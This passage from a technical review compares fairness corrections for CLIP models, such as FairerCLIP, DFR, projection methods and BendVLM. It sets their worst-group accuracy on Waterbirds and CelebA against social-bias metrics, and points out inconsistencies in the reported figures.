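| FairerCLIP | 83.4 | 0.02 | 83.8 | 0.005 |

They conclude that most methods other than FairerCLIP seem to amplify CLIP's bias. With ViT-L/14, every trained method except FairerCLIP does have a larger gap than the zero-shot classifier. But the zero-shot classifier's small gap is weak evidence of fairness, because the classifier is right only about half the time on a two-answer task, and random guessing gives a gap of zero.

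The linear probe is a better reference because it is about as accurate as the other trained methods. Compared with the probe, the contrastive adapter and both versions of DFR cut the gap by about half with ViT-L/14 and by more than three quarters with ResNet-50, and lost at most 1.6 points of average accuracy. This is the clearest case of methods designed for worst-group accuracy also improving a social-bias metric.

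#### The near-zero gaps

Dehdashtian and colleagues report FairerCLIP's gap with ResNet-50 as 0.02% in their table but 0.002% in the text. If they used the standard test set, which contains 7,715 men, changing the prediction for one man with high cheekbones would change the gap by at least 0.013 points. The difference between the two figures is therefore smaller than the effect of changing two such predictions.

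FairerCLIP's gaps of 0.02 and 0.005 points are surprisingly small. If the true-positive rate is near 84%, the gap's standard error is at least 0.5 points. Even for a perfectly fair classifier, the measured gap would fall within 0.02 points of zero at most 3% of the time, and within 0.005 points less than 1% of the time. Such results could come from choosing settings on the test pictures or from a mistake in units. If the reported values are actually fractions, the gaps are an unremarkable 2 and 0.5 points.

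There is a similar discrepancy in the gap after Dehdashtian and colleagues removed the terms that discourage dependence on sex. It rose to 0.195% according to the text and to 6.4% according to the table. The table gives 0.2% for a different version, so the text probably quotes the wrong row. A gap of 6.4% would be almost the same as the contrastive adapter's.

### How FairerCLIP works

FairerCLIP learns one transformation for image embeddings and one for text embeddings. Let $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ be the transformed embeddings, $Y$ the class and $S$ the sensitive or spurious attribute. The transformations maximise

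$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\text{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\text{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T).$$

The positive terms with $Y$ preserve information about the class, and the negative terms remove information about the attribute. The last term keeps images and texts aligned so CLIP can still compare them. The settings $\tau_I$ and $\tau_T$ control the strength of the debiasing.

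For the attribute, the measure of dependence is

$$\text{Dep}(Z,S)=\sum_j\sum_\beta \text{Cov}^2\big(Z_j,\beta(S)\big),$$

where $Z_j$ is one coordinate of the new embedding and the functions $\beta$ cover the possible ways of coding the attribute. The transformations themselves can be nonlinear, because they use kernels, which compare each input with the training examples.

Training takes five steps:

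1. Compute the CLIP embeddings once.
2. Have CLIP guess the attribute of each picture, and also the class if there are no class labels.
3. Hold the text transformation fixed and solve for the best image transformation. This has an exact solution.
4. Hold the image transformation fixed and solve for the text transformation in the same way.
5. Without class labels, guess the classes again from the new embeddings. Repeat from step 3.

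The method keeps its first guesses of the attribute because later embeddings contain less information about it. Updating the class guesses matters more, and raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA with ViT-L/14 from 81.1% to 86.1%.

Training is fast. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, FairerCLIP took 32 seconds and the contrastive adapter took 1,202.

#### What the dependence measure removes

Dehdashtian and colleagues state that $Z$ and $S$ are independent when $\text{Dep}(Z,S)=0$, but the formula guarantees only that the average of $Z$ is the same for each value of $S$. Suppose that $Z$ is 0 for every picture on water, and is $-1$ or $1$ equally often for pictures on land. The average is zero on both backgrounds, so $\text{Dep}(Z,S)=0$, but one can still tell the background of every picture from $Z$.

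Equal average scores across backgrounds can also be the wrong goal. In the Waterbirds training set, a perfect classifier that scores waterbirds 1 and landbirds 0 would average 0.85 on water backgrounds and 0.02 on land backgrounds. FairerCLIP would penalise this difference even though the classifier ignores the background. A strong enough penalty would make a water background lower the waterbird score. This may be why worst-group accuracy rises and then falls as the debiasing gets stronger.

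With two classes, FairerCLIP reduces each embedding to a single number. The cosine similarity between two such numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and $-1$ if they don't, which is enough to classify pictures but not to rank the top 1,000 on FairFace. Dehdashtian and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the pictures. If they used cosine similarity and broke the many ties at random, the results would tend to be balanced whether or not the method had removed any bias.

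### FairerCLIP on worst-group tests

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. "With labels" refers to class labels, since both versions use CLIP to predict the background or sex.

| Version | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6 / 77.3 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
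| Without labels | 74.8 / 81.4 | 80.4 / 84.7 | 78.1 / 85.1 | 86.1 / 88.0 |
| With labels | 75.4 / 84.3 | 81.5 / 85.0 | 86.0 / 92.2 | 85.2 / 87.8 |

Class labels clearly helped only with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. With both encoders, FairerCLIP performed well above the earlier estimate of what a better threshold alone might achieve on that dataset, so it must have changed how the classifier's scores rank the images.

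The penalty on the attribute accounts for most of the gain on CelebA. When Dehdashtian and colleagues removed it in the setting without labels, ViT-L/14 scored 75.0%, only 2.2 points above zero-shot.

With ResNet-50, FairerCLIP did worse than older methods. In the reruns, the contrastive adapter beat it by about 7 points on Waterbirds. On CelebA, upsampled DFR beat it by about 8 points, and calibrated projection beat the version of FairerCLIP without labels. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute the weaker results to ResNet-50's embeddings. On Waterbirds, these embeddings depend less on the type of bird than ViT-L/14's do (0.142 against 0.185 by a kernel measure) and more on the background (0.382 against 0.239).

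#### A test with 597 faces

Dehdashtian and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy on the Chicago Face Database. The task was to predict whether a person's attractiveness rating was above the mean, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained on 298 pictures, which leaves about 60 for choosing settings and 239 for testing.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 21.8 points for FairerCLIP and 53.7 for the contrastive adapter. The other methods failed almost completely on the worst group. In a separate comparison of more than 100 unmodified CLIP models, several also failed almost completely on the worst group.

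With about 60 test pictures per group, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so a 32-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But about 15 pictures per group are too few to choose settings reliably. As with CelebA's "attractive" label, the correct answers depend on the raters' taste, and two people with nearly equal ratings can fall on opposite sides of the mean.

### Other social-bias methods on worst-group tests

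In the *SegDebias* tests with ViT-L/14, BendVLM raised worst-group accuracy by 19.0 points over zero-shot on Waterbirds but lowered it by 1.9 points on CelebA. A better threshold alone might explain the Waterbirds gain. The CelebA result is more surprising, since sex is the kind of attribute BendVLM was designed for.

*BendVLM* (2024) reports a more favourable result on CelebA's hair colours, using worst-group AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. BendVLM's worst-group AUC was higher than the unmodified model's and roughly equal to that of both projection methods, with much lower MaxSkew.

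The two findings are compatible because AUC does not depend on the classification threshold. If every blond man scores 0.3 and every other man scores 0.1, the AUC for men is perfect, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.4 would miss every blond man.

*BendVLM* also tested DebiasCLIP, which had lower MaxSkew than either projection but reduced worst-group AUC below the unmodified model's. DebiasCLIP is probably the adversarial prompt array, which adds learned vectors to the prompt and trains them so that a second network can't predict the sensitive attribute. If so, a social-bias correction made the worst group harder to classify.

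Four other methods appear to have no worst-group accuracy on either benchmark, so their transfer is untested:

- SFID finds the embedding coordinates that reveal an attribute and replaces them with neutral values.
- SANER neutralises the attribute in text embeddings.
- The additive residual method trains a network to adjust image embeddings so that the attribute becomes harder to predict.
- Lian and colleagues' closed-form method removes part of the difference between group prompts.

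#### What the equal opportunity gaps imply

Lian and colleagues tested their method and SFID on blond-hair classification in CelebA, using four groups defined by sex and age. For each class, they measured the largest difference in true-positive rate between any two groups, then averaged the results over the two classes. With ViT-L/14, the average gap fell from 25.1 points to 23.6 for their method and 23.9 for SFID.

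They also report a maximum gap, which fell from 45.0 points to 40.1 with their method. The 45.0 can't have come from their printed formula, which averages the differences over all pairs of groups and takes the class with the larger average. With four groups, the average difference is at most two thirds of the largest one, so an average of 45.0 would require a largest difference of at least 67.5 points and a first measure of at least 33.7.

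The figures do fit if 45.0 is the largest difference. In that case, accuracy in the worst combination of sex, age and hair colour is at most 55% for the unmodified model and at most about 60% for Lian and colleagues' method. These limits don't show whether worst-group accuracy improved.

### Paired results

The next table combines the available pairs. Changes in worst-group accuracy are measured from zero-shot, in percentage points. The last column gives the social-bias metric before and after the correction. "Cheekbones" is the equal opportunity difference for high cheekbones, "FairFace" is MaxSkew for sex, and "sex and age" is Lian and colleagues' average gap for hair colour.

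| Method | Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA | Social-bias metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | ResNet-50 | −26.4 | −62.8 | Cheekbones, 5.8 → 19.0 |
| Linear probe | ViT-L/14 | +20.1 | −42.4 | Cheekbones, 2.8 → 14.0 |
| DFR, upsampled | ResNet-50 | +14.6 | +14.0 | Cheekbones, 5.8 → 4.1 |
| DFR, upsampled | ViT-L/14 | +21.2 | +11.1 | Cheekbones, 2.8 → 6.6 |
| Contrastive adapter | ResNet-50 | +42.9 | +12.5 | Cheekbones, 5.8 → 1.0 |
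| Contrastive adapter | ViT-L/14 | +40.0 | +11.1 | Cheekbones, 2.8 → 6.3 |
| FairerCLIP, with labels | ResNet-50 | +35.8 | +5.6 | Cheekbones, 5.8 → 0.02 |
| FairerCLIP, with labels | ViT-L/14 | +40.7 | +12.4 | Cheekbones, 2.8 → 0.005 |
| FairerCLIP, without labels | ViT-L/14 | +32.8 | +13.3 | FairFace, 0.206 → 0.099 |
| Plain projection | ViT-L/14 | +16.1 (?) | −1.7 | FairFace, 0.206 → 0.349 |
| Calibrated projection | ViT-L/14 | +23.5 | +3.3 | FairFace, 0.206 → 0.200 |
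| Calibrated projection | ViT-B/32 | +13.6 | −1.0 | FairFace, 0.206 → 0.102 |
| PRISM | ViT-L/14 | +47.8 | +11.2 | Sex and age, 25.1 → 23.9 |
| RoboShot | ViT-L/14 | +13.3 | +9.2 | Sex and age, 25.1 → 23.3 |
| BendVLM | ViT-L/14 | +19.0 | −1.9 | MaxSkew fell, on CelebA |
| SFID | ViT-L/14 | Untested | Untested | Sex and age, 25.1 → 23.9 |
| Lian and colleagues' method | ViT-L/14 | Untested | Untested | Sex and age, 25.1 → 23.6 |

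(The worst-group changes for RoboShot and for calibrated projection with ViT-B/32 come from Lu and colleagues. The uncertain Waterbirds entry for plain projection is the one that may contain a copying mistake. *PRISM* lists that accuracy as 45.3%, the same as zero-shot, instead of 61.4%.)

The retrained methods ranked similarly on the two kinds of metric. With ViT-L/14, methods with higher worst-group accuracy on hair colour also had smaller gaps on cheekbones, apart from ties. With ResNet-50, the linear probe and ordinary adapter were worst on both, but the order of the better methods changed. Both tasks use CelebA with sex as the group attribute, so the rankings may not be as similar for other attributes.

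The text-based corrections show no such pattern. With ViT-B/32, calibrated projection halved MaxSkew but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy but barely changed MaxSkew. In Lian and colleagues' rerun with ViT-L/14, it widened the sex and age gap from 25.1 to 26.1 points.

### Refitted recipes and reused models

In almost all of these pairs, researchers refitted the method for each task. The contrastive adapters that classified hair colour and cheekbones are separate networks. Dehdashtian and colleagues trained FairerCLIP separately on Waterbirds, CelebA, FairFace and the Chicago Face Database, with different settings for each. Calibrated projection needs no training, but Chuang and colleagues wrote new prompts for each task.

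The results therefore don't show that a model repaired for one purpose is also fair for another, and for projection there is evidence against this. A projection matrix built from pairs that mention only sex would be the easiest to reuse, but with ResNet-50 on CelebA it did much worse than no correction.

Chuang and colleagues did reuse a matrix within social-bias research. They built one from prompts about 80 professions, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and used it to edit the prompts of an image generator, Stable Diffusion. The correction carried over to 20 other professions, but its effect was small. The average share of the more common sex, as classified by CLIP, fell from about 79% to 75%. They built another matrix from the names of 100 animals to make the generator show waterbirds on land.

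Lian and colleagues come closest to testing a fitted model on a different kind of data. They report that FairerCLIP, SFID and prompt arrays, which learned their corrections from face datasets such as FairFace, did poorly on pictures of whole bodies. On FACET, an occupation recognition task, FairerCLIP with ViT-L/14 increased the average gap between men and women from 8.9 to 9.2 points.

Their search results fit this account less well, because FairerCLIP reduced MaxSkew on both Flickr30K and COCO. On hair colour in CelebA, a face dataset, it narrowed the sex and age gap only from 25.1 to 24.0 points.
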